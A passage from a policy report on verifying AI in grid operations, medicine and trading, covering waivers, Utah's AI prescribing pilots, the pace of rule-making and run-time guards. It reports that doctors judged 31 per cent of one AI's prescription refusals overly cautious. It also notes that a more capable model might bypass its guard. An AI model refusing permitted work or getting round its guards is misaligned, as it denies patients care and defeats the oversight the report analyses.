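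Operating experience cannot settle the argument in time. By the 3/n rule, showing that p is below 0.4 per cent takes about 750 independent system-years without a failure. A manufacturer's pumps all run the same model and may receive the same faulty update, so for a shared fault, a year of the whole fleet counts as roughly one trial, even if the fleet has 100,000 pumps and logs 750 system-years in a few days. One failure-free year rules out only values of p above 95 per cent, and ten years rule out only those above 26 per cent.

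None of this shows that p is high. If p is 0.1 per cent, the waiver saves a net 150 lives a year, and refusing it is a serious mistake.

### How large the gap is

When a system with a run-time guard performs worse than an unverified one, the difference comes from the guard's safety margin. In the earlier example of three transmission lines, a guard that allowed for errors in the utility's records reduced the lines' usable capacity by about 9 per cent. Verifying a neural network directly can reduce performance much more. The provably robust image classifiers described earlier classified at most 84 per cent of small photographs correctly, compared with about 99 per cent for the best ordinary classifiers.

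On the grid, even a noticeable performance gap may be worth accepting. Switching could save PJM's customers more than $100 million a year, and a guard that blocked some of it might forfeit, say, $10 million of that. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. If a similar blackout cost $6 billion, removing the guard would save money on average only if it raised the annual chance of such a blackout by less than about one in 600.

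The gap looks largest in medicine, where general-purpose models compete with people rather than with verified AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Written cases are easier for a model than real patients, but the result casts doubt on relying on a doctor's review as the main safeguard, because the doctors gained little from a tool that outscored them.

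*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 real visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, though their patients did not report significantly better outcomes. OpenAI took part in the study. The models in both studies are now far behind the best, so the gap has probably grown.

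Nobody can verify a system that gives general medical advice, so a strict rule would leave clinicians who use one with no AI. Pressure for waivers will therefore be strongest for the uses where verification helps least.

Trading firms have a weaker claim to a waiver than hospitals do, because much of one trader's profit is another's loss. A hard block set at a sensible level also barely hinders a trading firm, because normal orders never reach it. In a contest that the start-up Nof1 ran in autumn 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Four of them lost money, though the contest was too short to show much and better models have appeared since.

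### Exceptions to grid security standards

When FERC approved the first mandatory CIP standards in 2008, some utilities owned long-lived equipment that could not meet them. Order No. 706 allowed technical feasibility exceptions so that utilities would not have to replace this equipment early. A utility had to apply to NERC, explain why the equipment could not comply, propose compensating measures that gave at least comparable security, and plan for eventually doing without the exception. NERC's rules listed six circumstances that could justify an exception.

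Utilities found the process slow. They had to seek approval again whenever they added equipment to an existing exception, even if the risk and the compensating measures stayed the same. In 2024 NERC proposed to replace the phrase "where technically feasible" in nine requirements with "per system capability", and to add the new phrase to six requirements that had never allowed exceptions. If a utility could demonstrate that a system was incapable of a required action, it would choose an equally effective alternative without seeking approval, and keep records for its auditors. NERC's example of such a system was a "black box" device with few settings.

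NERC had simple hardware in mind, but a verification requirement that applied only "per system capability" would excuse the AI systems that most need verification. A utility could truthfully say that nobody can verify its vendor's large neural network. A drafting team could avoid this by requiring a verified guard around the AI instead.

In Order No. 919, issued in March 2026, FERC (2026) accepted that utilities still need exceptions 15 years after the process began. Satellite clocks and door controllers, for example, still cannot meet some requirements. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, expected new exceptions too, because some emerging technologies have the same problem. FERC approved the self-applied exception but was not willing to rely on audits to supervise it. It ordered NERC to provide three things:

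- clear criteria for using the exception, including a duty to adopt alternative safeguards
- mandatory reports from utilities on which requirement they cannot meet, why, and what they do instead
- an annual report to FERC with anonymised totals, the kinds of equipment involved and the kinds of safeguards

This compromise is reasonable for door controllers but leaves a gap for AI, because a utility can start using the exception before anyone else has judged whether the substitute is as good. FERC would learn of a poor substitute from reports or audits, perhaps after the system had been running for months.

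### Enforcement discretion and emergency authorisation

The FDA can relax a requirement without amending it, by announcing that it does not intend to enforce it. It does this for some software that gives doctors a single recommendation. This enforcement discretion is quick, and outsiders can rarely challenge it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

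The FDA's experience with COVID-19 antibody tests shows the danger of relying on companies' own results. In March 2020 it let companies sell these tests without authorisation if they had validated the tests themselves and notified the agency. Many inaccurate tests reached the market. In May the FDA told manufacturers to apply for authorisation and submit their data within ten business days, and two of its officials later wrote that the March policy had been flawed. Manufacturers had a strong incentive to judge their own results favourably, as would a company seeking a waiver for an AI system.

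Emergency use authorisation, a more formal power, lets the FDA allow an unapproved product if it reasonably believes that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. In March 2021 the FDA authorised an armband from Tiger Tech that used machine learning to look for signs associated with COVID-19. The power depends on a government declaration about a threat such as a disease or a chemical attack, so a company could not obtain an authorisation merely because its AI outperformed a verified rival. The condition that there be no adequate alternative would still be a good model for waivers from verification, because the case for a waiver weakens once a comparable verified product exists.

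### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than these federal waivers by letting AI make a decision that the law reserves for licensed professionals. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of AI Policy that can temporarily adjust how state rules apply to an AI product. The head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign any adjustment, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

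Doctronic, an AI health company, signed an agreement in October 2025 to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of 12 months, which can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce specified rules while the company complies with the agreement. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, and patients keep their right to sue. The AI cannot start a new treatment, change an old one or renew controlled substances. It can renew only drugs on a fixed list, which includes some with serious risks, such as the blood thinner apixaban.

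Doctors review less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One | Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients | A doctor approves every prescription for 100 patients |
| Two | Doctors check every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them, for 500 patients |
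| Three | Doctors check 5 to 10 per cent each month | A doctor checks a sample each week |

The samples are too small to reveal rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the state could be 95 per cent confident only that the AI endangered fewer than about 1.2 per cent of patients. If they still found none after 1,250 patients, the limit would be about 0.24 per cent. In the third stage, any given dangerous renewal has at most a one-in-ten chance of being sampled.

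Doctronic's early results were good but not conclusive. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one doctor agreed with 97 per cent of the recommendations overall. Both doctors disagreed with the AI's recommendation to renew in about 2 per cent of all requests. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

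Doctors also judged 31 per cent of the AI's clinical refusals to be overly cautious. The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the retuned system would differ slightly from the one the doctors reviewed. The agreement lists benchmarks for each stage, including agreement rates, but sets no pass marks, so the state will have to decide what results are good enough.

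In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The board only advises the division, so it could not force a suspension. Its members had learned of the pilot after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the Utah Office of AI Policy has since set up a joint working group with them. In May, the office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records as a condition of the pilot.

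The programme has since grown quickly. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reports that Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health to renew some psychiatric drugs. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that in the autumn Utah moved from renewals to new prescriptions with Nolla Health, whose service starts at $4.99 a month. Nolla's pilot ends on October 5, 2027. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations, and that the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. An engineer could prove that the system obeys this last restriction, and Utah could have asked for that proof.

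Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), points out that state waivers cannot set aside federal law, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The system analyses photographs of patients' faces and eventually prescribes without a doctor's prior approval, so it would be hard to fit within the exclusion for decision support software.

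### Exemptions and no-action letters in finance

American securities law lets the SEC exempt companies from its rules when this serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. The market access rule gives the SEC a similar power to exempt brokers, and the CFTC can grant exemptions for derivatives. If the SEC added a proof requirement to the market access rule, a broker could ask for an exemption without any change in the law.

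Agency staff can also tell a company, in a no-action letter, that they will not recommend enforcement if it does what it described in its request. The letter does not change the rule and covers only the facts in the request. No-action letters would suit AI badly, because a firm that retrained its model every month might soon be doing something its letter did not cover.

One such letter shows how long temporary relief can last. European rules that took effect in January 2018 led fund managers to pay brokers separately for research, and American law might have treated brokers that accepted the money as investment advisers. SEC staff promised relief for 30 months, then extended it by three years. They let it lapse in July 2023, after five and a half years, but firms had good reason to expect the first extension.

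### Federal sandboxes and deregulation

Federal policy has generally favoured waivers over new rules. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended regulatory sandboxes, as FedScoop noted. These programmes let companies try out products under relaxed rules.

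Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create a regulatory sandbox for AI in September 2025. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he argues that entrepreneurs need room to build and compete within guardrails. The bill, whose text is in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from almost any federal rule that stood in the way of an AI product. An FDA special control or an SEC rule requiring proof would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a NERC standard would, because NERC is not a federal agency.

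The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to decide and could extend that once by 30 days. If the agency did not answer, the White House office would presume that it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office, which could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The office would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

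These defaults favour the applicant at every step. An agency with few AI specialists might not finish examining a safety argument in four months, and the bill would then treat its silence as consent. The bill also defines harms narrowly. A health and safety risk must be "likely to cause" bodily harm or death. A system with a 1 per cent annual chance of killing 50,000 people is not "likely" to do so in the ordinary sense, so an agency might have trouble counting that risk. Economic damage means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which seems to exclude most losses from a market crash.

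Critics have focused on the powers the bill would give the White House. An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objected to the automatic approvals and called the power to override agencies unprecedented. According to Lawfare, companies might escape some rules permanently, and the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* describes the bill as a means of broad deregulation. Cruz replies that a sandbox is not a free pass, because companies using AI must still follow the same laws as everyone else.

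The bill has had no recorded action since the day Cruz introduced it, when it was referred to a Senate committee (Legisletter, *S. 2750*). Its prospects may worsen in January, when Democrats take over the majority (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). But a strict verification law would also be hard to pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a month in which AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with the president while binding bills stalled in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new Congress to want more regulation and the administration to be ready to veto it.

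State programmes also face uncertainty because a bipartisan House proposal from June would let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

### The cost of delay

The best evidence for granting waivers comes from the history of drug regulation. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs each year then fell by more than half. He concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other researchers found that several important drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a delay known as the drug lag.

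Congress responded in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. However, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

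This history supports faster decisions, but it gives less support to waivers. The 1992 reform paid for more reviewers and kept the same standard of evidence. The equivalent for AI would be to fund proof tools and expert reviewers so that verification takes months rather than years. Harm from a drug also tends to appear one patient at a time, which gives doctors time to notice it, whereas a faulty update to an insulin controller could reach every user overnight.

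Companies can also overstate the harm from delay. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths a year, or roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1 per cent of the country's population. But Pavelle's definition of friction includes being unable to afford a drug, which an AI that renews prescriptions cannot fix. The pilot's benefit must therefore be much smaller than 375 lives a year, although it could still be worth having.

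### Shared failures, permanent exceptions and lost demand

A regulator that considers waivers one at a time can underestimate their combined risk. If 50 hospitals each receive a waiver for a different product, but all the products use the same general-purpose model, one fault in that model could affect all 50. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and at airlines. Using different models reduces this risk less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

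Temporary exceptions also tend to last. When Congress created the modern device rules in 1976, it let some types of high-risk device use the easier 510(k) route until the FDA required full approval for them. The FDA did not require it for all-metal hip replacements until 2016. In 2010, DePuy had recalled one such hip, cleared through 510(k), after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. The FDA could have ended the exception sooner, but it had no deadline that would have made it act.

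Even a single sensible waiver can weaken the commercial case for verification. A manufacturer that pays for a proof expects the requirement to keep unverified rivals out, or at least to make them pay too. If the regulator excuses those rivals because their products perform better, the manufacturer gets neither benefit. Other companies will notice, and fewer will invest in verification. The performance gap then stays wide, which strengthens the next applicant's case for a waiver.

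### Terms that could limit the damage

Refusing every waiver would be simpler, but people would sometimes die as a result, and Congress may override a regulator that never grants one. The terms of existing waivers vary widely.

| Waiver | Who approves it | Substitute safeguard | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility exception | NERC | Comparable security measures | When the utility completes its plan to remove it |
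| "Per system capability" exception | Nobody in advance | Alternative that the utility chooses | No fixed date |
| Emergency use authorisation | FDA | Conditions that the FDA attaches | When the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it |
| Utah pilot (Doctronic) | AI office and licensing division | Review by doctors | After 12 months, or up to 24 with an extension |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Agency, or the White House on appeal | Terms of a written agreement | After two years, or up to ten with renewals |

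An expiry date works only if the waiver ends by default and renewing it takes a fresh decision. The SANDBOX Act instead obliges the White House office to renew in most cases. A better rule would require the company to show new evidence and, following the FDA's emergency test, would refuse renewal once an adequate verified product is available. Suppliers of verified products would then know that a good enough product could win the whole market. The regulator also needs a plan for users who have come to depend on the system. When the FDA ended its relaxed pandemic policies for devices in 2023, it gave manufacturers 180 days to comply or leave the market.

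A cap on the number of users limits the loss if the regulator has misjudged p, but it does not change how low p must be to justify a waiver. If the insulin controller in the invented example served only 2 per cent of its users, it would save 4 lives a year and its worst failure would kill 1,000 people. The waiver would still be worthwhile only if p were below 0.4 per cent, because the cap reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. To limit shared failures, the cap has to apply to the combined users of all products that use the same underlying model, not to each company separately.

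A regulator can enforce such a cap only if companies report which model they use. FERC's order leaves NERC free to collect further information about exceptions, so NERC could add the model and its version to the form. Reports should also cover near misses, which may be the only warning of a rare disaster. The reviewers should not work for the company. Utah's monthly reports and staged reviews are better than most existing arrangements, but the state should set pass marks before each stage begins. Otherwise it will be hard to hold back a popular service when the results are ambiguous. Liability also helps, although no company could pay for 50,000 deaths. According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic has accepted that it and its doctors are liable for problems that its AI causes.

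The most valuable condition is a verified fallback, with a guard that decides when to use it. Suppose the regulator excuses the insulin controller's neural network from verification but requires a verified guard around it, which limits the worst failure to 500 deaths. The waiver would then reduce expected deaths if p were below 40 per cent, and about six independent failure-free years would be enough to show that p is this low, rather than 750. The guard might block some useful doses, so the controller might save 150 lives a year instead of 200, but the waiver would still reduce expected deaths if p were below 30 per cent.

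This kind of waiver leaves a market for verified products, because every company that receives one must buy or build a guard. Regulators can also defend this kind most easily after an accident. Where no guard can judge the output, as with open-ended medical advice, a regulator can restrict the AI to a short list of approved actions, as Nolla says it does, or keep a doctor in charge and accept that the doctor will miss some of the AI's mistakes.

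## Whether sector rules can keep pace with new models

A verification rule can fall behind AI in two ways. The regulator may take years to write it, which mainly reduces safety because companies can use unverified systems in the meantime. Once the rule applies, each new model may need fresh verification. Companies that obey the rule may then be left with older models than everyone else, and the main effect is worse performance.

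### How long rules have taken

Regulators have often needed between five and ten years to get from recognising a technical problem to a settled rule.

| Subject | Problem recognised | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines in grid systems | FERC inquiry, February 2020 | Compliance due in 2028 | About 8 years |
| Solar and battery sites that cut out after faults | First large disturbance, August 2016 | Standard in effect, October 2026 | About 10 years |
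| Updates to AI medical devices | FDA discussion paper, April 2019 | Final guidance, December 2024 | 5 years 8 months |
| Automated futures trading | CFTC request for comment, September 2013 | Three principles, December 2020 | 7 years 3 months |
| Data centres as users of electricity | Large disconnection in Virginia, July 2024 | Standards filed November 2026, with duties from 2027 at the earliest | At least 2½ years |

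Virtual machines let one physical computer do the work of several. They were already routine in ordinary data centres when FERC asked in 2020 whether its security standards discouraged utilities from using them. NERC filed revised standards in July 2024, 53 months after the inquiry began. FERC took another 20 months to approve them and gave utilities about two years to comply, with the option of adopting them early, after 6, 12 or 18 months, according to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks regulations. Even narrow changes take FERC a long time. A rule strengthening security for low-impact systems, which FERC (2026) approved at the same time, had been waiting since December 2024.

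Nobody had a strong safety reason to hurry the virtual machine rules, which mostly removed an obstacle to useful technology. There was such a reason for inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines that led nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power to cut out. Similar events followed elsewhere. In October 2023, FERC issued Order No. 901, which directed NERC to write standards and divided the work into three tranches because there was so much of it. NERC filed the second tranche in November 2025 (FERC 2026), and the last was due on November 4, 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

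The standard requiring these sites to stay connected through brief disturbances took effect on October 1, 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026*, 2026), ten years after the fire. By then NERC had published a guide to enforcement discretion for the standard, as Texas RE noted in August.

Even a duty to report these events took more than five years. NERC's reporting thresholds were designed for large conventional power stations and did not cover many failures at solar sites. A November 2020 NERC report on one such failure recommended improvements, but the project to change the reporting standard began only in May 2023. The first draft received 32 per cent of the vote. The finished version went to NERC's board in June 2026 (NERC, *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting*, 2026). Until it takes effect, NERC must rely on voluntary reports for many of these events, and those take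 much longer to arrive. A duty to report near misses involving AI could easily meet the same resistance.

The FDA first proposed change plans for AI devices in April 2019, when OpenAI's most capable language model was GPT-2. The agency published an action plan in January 2021, draft guidance in April 2023 and the current version in August 2025. Manufacturers could propose plans before the guidance was final, so the delay mainly left them unsure what the FDA would accept.

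In finance, the CFTC took more than seven years to get from its first request for comment on automated trading to the three principles that replaced Regulation AT. The SEC was much quicker with its market access rule for brokers, which it proposed in January 2010 and adopted that November. Most of the duties applied from July 2011. The flash crash of May 2010 had made it harder to argue that brokers could do without automatic checks, and many brokers already ran them.

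### Why the data-centre standards moved faster

NERC's recent work on data centres was even faster, at least up to filing. It is the best recent evidence of how quickly NERC can write a standard when it wants to, but it sets no precedent for judging AI software because it concerns electricity demand, not AI in control rooms.

Data centres usually have backup generators, and their equipment may switch to them within seconds when the voltage on the grid dips. If many data centres do this together, the grid suddenly has too much power and its voltage and frequency can rise. In July 2024 about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared this way in northern Virginia. NERC's board noted in April 2026 that planning studies had failed to predict such losses, which NERC had been analysing since 2022.

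The main steps were:

- **September 2025:** NERC issued an alert recommending better practices for connecting large users of power.
- **March 18, 2026:** NERC's Standards Committee authorised work on a standard.
- **May 4:** NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind.
- **July 16:** FERC ordered NERC to file standards by December 31.
- **August 19:** NERC published drafts for comment.
- **September 9 to 18:** The industry held its first ballots.
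- **By October 15:** The drafts passed their final ballot, as Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, reported.
- **November:** NERC filed its proposal with FERC.

NERC took eight months from authorising the work to filing the result. FERC's order probably did not determine that pace, because NERC had chosen the same deadline for itself in March. But the order made it much harder for NERC to postpone the filing. FERC explained in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) that it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

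NERC also drafted the standards while it was still deciding which data centres would have to register with it, and used the alert to advise grid companies in the meantime. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) calls this a "three-pronged, concurrent approach". The first formal comment period lasted 30 days, according to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026), compared with 45 days for the solar reporting standard.

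The main reason was that NERC left out the hardest questions. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation for the Texas grid operator, describes a strategy of reusing existing language, focusing on processes and avoiding technical details that are still changing. The first of the three new standards, for example, draws on four older ones. The new standards would require data centres to supply information for grid studies, install recording equipment, keep in contact with grid operators and follow their instructions.

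NERC's first-phase rules would not require data centres to stay connected when the voltage briefly dips. On July 22, 2026, six days after FERC's order, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centres in the PJM region switched from the grid to their own generators after a routine disturbance. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). NERC has left the connection requirement for a second phase, and Meier expects the drafting to continue into 2027. Rather than wait, PJM proposed its own rules to FERC on November 16.

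A first phase for AI could work the same way. NERC could quickly require utilities to list the AI tools that influence real-time operations, record what the tools recommend and tell neighbouring operators about failures. These duties would resemble existing ones, so a drafting team could borrow language from current standards. NERC's standards have nothing similar to borrow for a requirement for proof, and there has been no event like the one in July to persuade companies to vote for it. NERC might therefore finish the paperwork duties quickly and then spend years on the proof requirement, which is the part that makes the AI safer.

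### How often models change

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about one every three months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and two successors by the end of that year. New models have continued to appear at least as quickly since. At one release every three months, a developer would issue about 24 models between FERC's inquiry into virtual machines and its approval of the new standards, and two or three even during NERC's eight months of work on data centres.

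Each release can also be much more capable than the last. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its estimate was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, released nine months later. At that rate, the length doubles about every four months, compared with about every seven months in METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. The best models can now complete tasks well over five hours long.

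A regulator should avoid writing a particular model, benchmark or pass mark into a rule. A test that separates good systems from bad ones when drafting starts may be too easy for all of them by the time the rule takes effect.

The comparison with METR's figures exaggerates the problem for some uses. A small neural network that predicts power flows or proposes insulin doses does not become twice as good every four months, because the available data and the physics or biology limit what it can achieve. The mismatch in pace is greatest where companies want to use general-purpose models.

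### How far a verified system falls behind

Suppose that verifying a model takes V months and that capability on some measure doubles every D months. The newest verified model then came out V months before the newest model, which is 2^(V/D) times as capable on that measure. If verification takes 12 months and capability doubles every 6, the newest model is four times as capable as the newest verified one.

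| Time to verify | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that capability grows steadily, that verification starts on the day of release and succeeds, and that verification does not change how well the model performs. But a model trained to be easy to verify may perform worse from the start, as the results for provably robust image classifiers showed.

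The calculation also assumes that engineers can verify several models at once. If they have to finish one before starting the next, then with V = 12, a verified model is 12 months old when it enters service and 24 months old when its replacement arrives. If D is 6, the factor rises from 4 to 16 over that year before dropping back to 4.

The calculation also overstates the gap by assuming that companies that do not have to verify a model can use it immediately. They still need time to test and install it. If that takes U months, and a company that also verifies the model takes V months in total, the factor becomes 2^((V − U)/D). A utility that would have taken six months without verification is behind by a factor of two instead of four.

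A newer model that can finish software tasks four times as long won't necessarily do a verified product's job four times as well. In insulin dosing, for example, it can't make injected insulin act sooner. If the extra capability makes little difference to a patient's glucose level, a manufacturer loses little by using last year's model. The difference could be large for open-ended medical advice, but nobody can verify such advice at all, so V is effectively infinite and faster paperwork would not help.

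### What a guard avoids

A run-time guard avoids much of this delay, because its proof still holds when a manufacturer installs a new model. The manufacturer only has to check that the guard is unchanged and that the model still cannot bypass it. V then falls almost to zero for the safety property, however quickly models improve.

The manufacturer still has to test whether the new model does its job well. It would have to do that even without a verification rule, so the testing belongs mostly in U and adds little to the gap.

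A more capable model may make mistakes in the guard's assumptions more dangerous. Suppose a guard allows slightly too much power on a transmission line because the utility's records are wrong. A strong optimiser would probably propose actions close to the limit more often than a weak one, because that is where it can save the most money. The proof would still be correct, but the false assumption would matter more often. Utilities should therefore check after each model change whether the AI is operating closer to the guard's limits, and widen the margin if they doubt their data.

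A new model may also have abilities the old one lacked. If a tool that could only recommend switching actions can now write programs or send messages to staff, it may affect the grid without going through the guard. The utility would have to close those routes or extend the guard to cover them.

The guard can also go out of date because the grid changes. If the guard in the illustrative grid standard relies on customers staying connected after the loss of a line or generator, the event of July 22 breaks that assumption. On the imaginary grid described earlier, where an imbalance of 1,000 megawatts moves the frequency by 0.1 hertz, the sudden loss of 3,900 megawatts of demand would raise the frequency by 0.39 hertz. Engineers would have to add the data centres' behaviour to the model and repeat the proof, even if the AI had not changed. The information that data centres would provide under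 NERC's new standards could help them do that.

### Rules that need fewer amendments

The simplest way to deal with slow rule-making is to write rules that rarely need changing. A rule that sets an outcome, such as keeping the load on a power line within a limit, applies to whatever technology comes next. ESMA, for example, can apply Europe's 2017 RTS 6 to trading systems that use generative AI.

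Outcome-based rules move some of the work from the people who write the rule to those who enforce it. If a utility must hold "an equally strong quantitative argument", somebody has to decide which arguments are strong enough, and auditors in different regions may disagree at first. That is still better than waiting for a perfect definition, provided the regulator publishes its decisions so that companies can learn from them.

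Consensus standards can supply the missing detail, and engineers can revise them without a new law. But when an American agency writes a standard into a regulation, it adopts a particular edition and must amend the regulation to adopt a later one. The FDA's rule on quality systems, for example, uses the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, which was almost ten years old when the rule took effect. The FDA also keeps a list of recognised standards, which it can update without amending a regulation. It could therefore put the duty to supply a proof in a special control and leave the format of the proof to a recognised standard.

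Standards bodies can be late too, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules showed.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's change control plans reduce the second delay. A plan can handle monthly retraining well, but it would be less useful for replacing one developer's general-purpose model with another's. The FDA expects the listed changes to be specific and limited, and a manufacturer cannot describe a model that does not exist yet.

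A verified guard might let the manufacturer request a broader plan, under which it could install any model that passed fixed accuracy tests as long as the guard did not change. The guard could make the FDA more confident about the worst case, but the FDA might still refuse, since fixed tests could miss a new model's weaknesses in treating particular groups of patients.

The same idea would work in the other two sectors. NERC could write a standard that lets utilities change models freely behind an unchanged guard, and ESMA could require less retesting for such changes. Neither regulator would need to approve each model separately.

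### Alerts

NERC can issue an alert much faster than a standard. Its board approved the Level 3 alert on data centres on April 16, 2026, and NERC published it on May 4. Grid companies had to acknowledge it within a week and answer 33 questions by August 3, so NERC could collect information from across the industry less than four months after the board's approval.

The alert recommended seven "essential actions", including better models of data centres and direct communication with them. But Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that these actions are not mandatory and that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Companies only have to reply to the alert. NERC has used its highest level of alert only three times, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, and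 companies might take less notice if it became routine.

An alert would be a sensible first step for AI in control rooms. NERC could ask every transmission operator which AI tools it uses, what happens when the supplier changes a model, and whether an independent program checks each recommended action. It could recommend guards at the same time. Replies to the 2025 alert showed how quickly demand from data centres might grow, and the board cited them when it approved the stronger alert. Replies about AI could similarly help a drafting team, and would show whether the problem is urgent enough for a standard.

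### NERC's reform of its own process

NERC knows that it is slow, and in late 2023 it changed its procedures to allow shorter comment periods and let some projects skip the final ballot. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), by the task force that designed the latest reforms, reports that staff found only modest time savings. One part of the effort backfired. An advisory group wanted to use a quicker, informal comment procedure for proposals that NERC's technical committee had already endorsed. The idea did not win enough support, so NERC clarified the existing rule instead, and staff then saw more of these proposals go through the longer formal procedure.

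The new reforms go further, with fewer voters and earlier technical review, but they have also taken time. The board set up the task force in February 2025, and Texas RE's schedule put the industry's vote on the rule changes 20 months later. The transition may also cause delays. Meier writes that it is uncertain how two further proposals on data centres will start, because the reforms would retire the Standards Committee, which normally accepts such proposals.

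NERC's reforms can also shorten only NERC's part of the process. If they had halved the 53 months between FERC's inquiry into virtual machines and NERC's petition, utilities would still have faced 20 months of FERC review and about 24 months to comply. The total would have fallen from roughly 97 months to 71, or almost six years. A verification rule could take effect sooner if it set a shorter compliance period for utilities that buy a guard already proved by its supplier.

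### Faster proofs

AI-assisted proof addresses the second delay. If it cut verification from 12 months to one, and capability doubled every six months, the verified system would trail by a factor of about 1.1 instead of four. AI companies would speed up verification as well as capability growth, because better models can write better proofs. The gap depends only on the ratio of verification time to doubling time (V/D), so if progress in AI halved both, the gap would stay the same.

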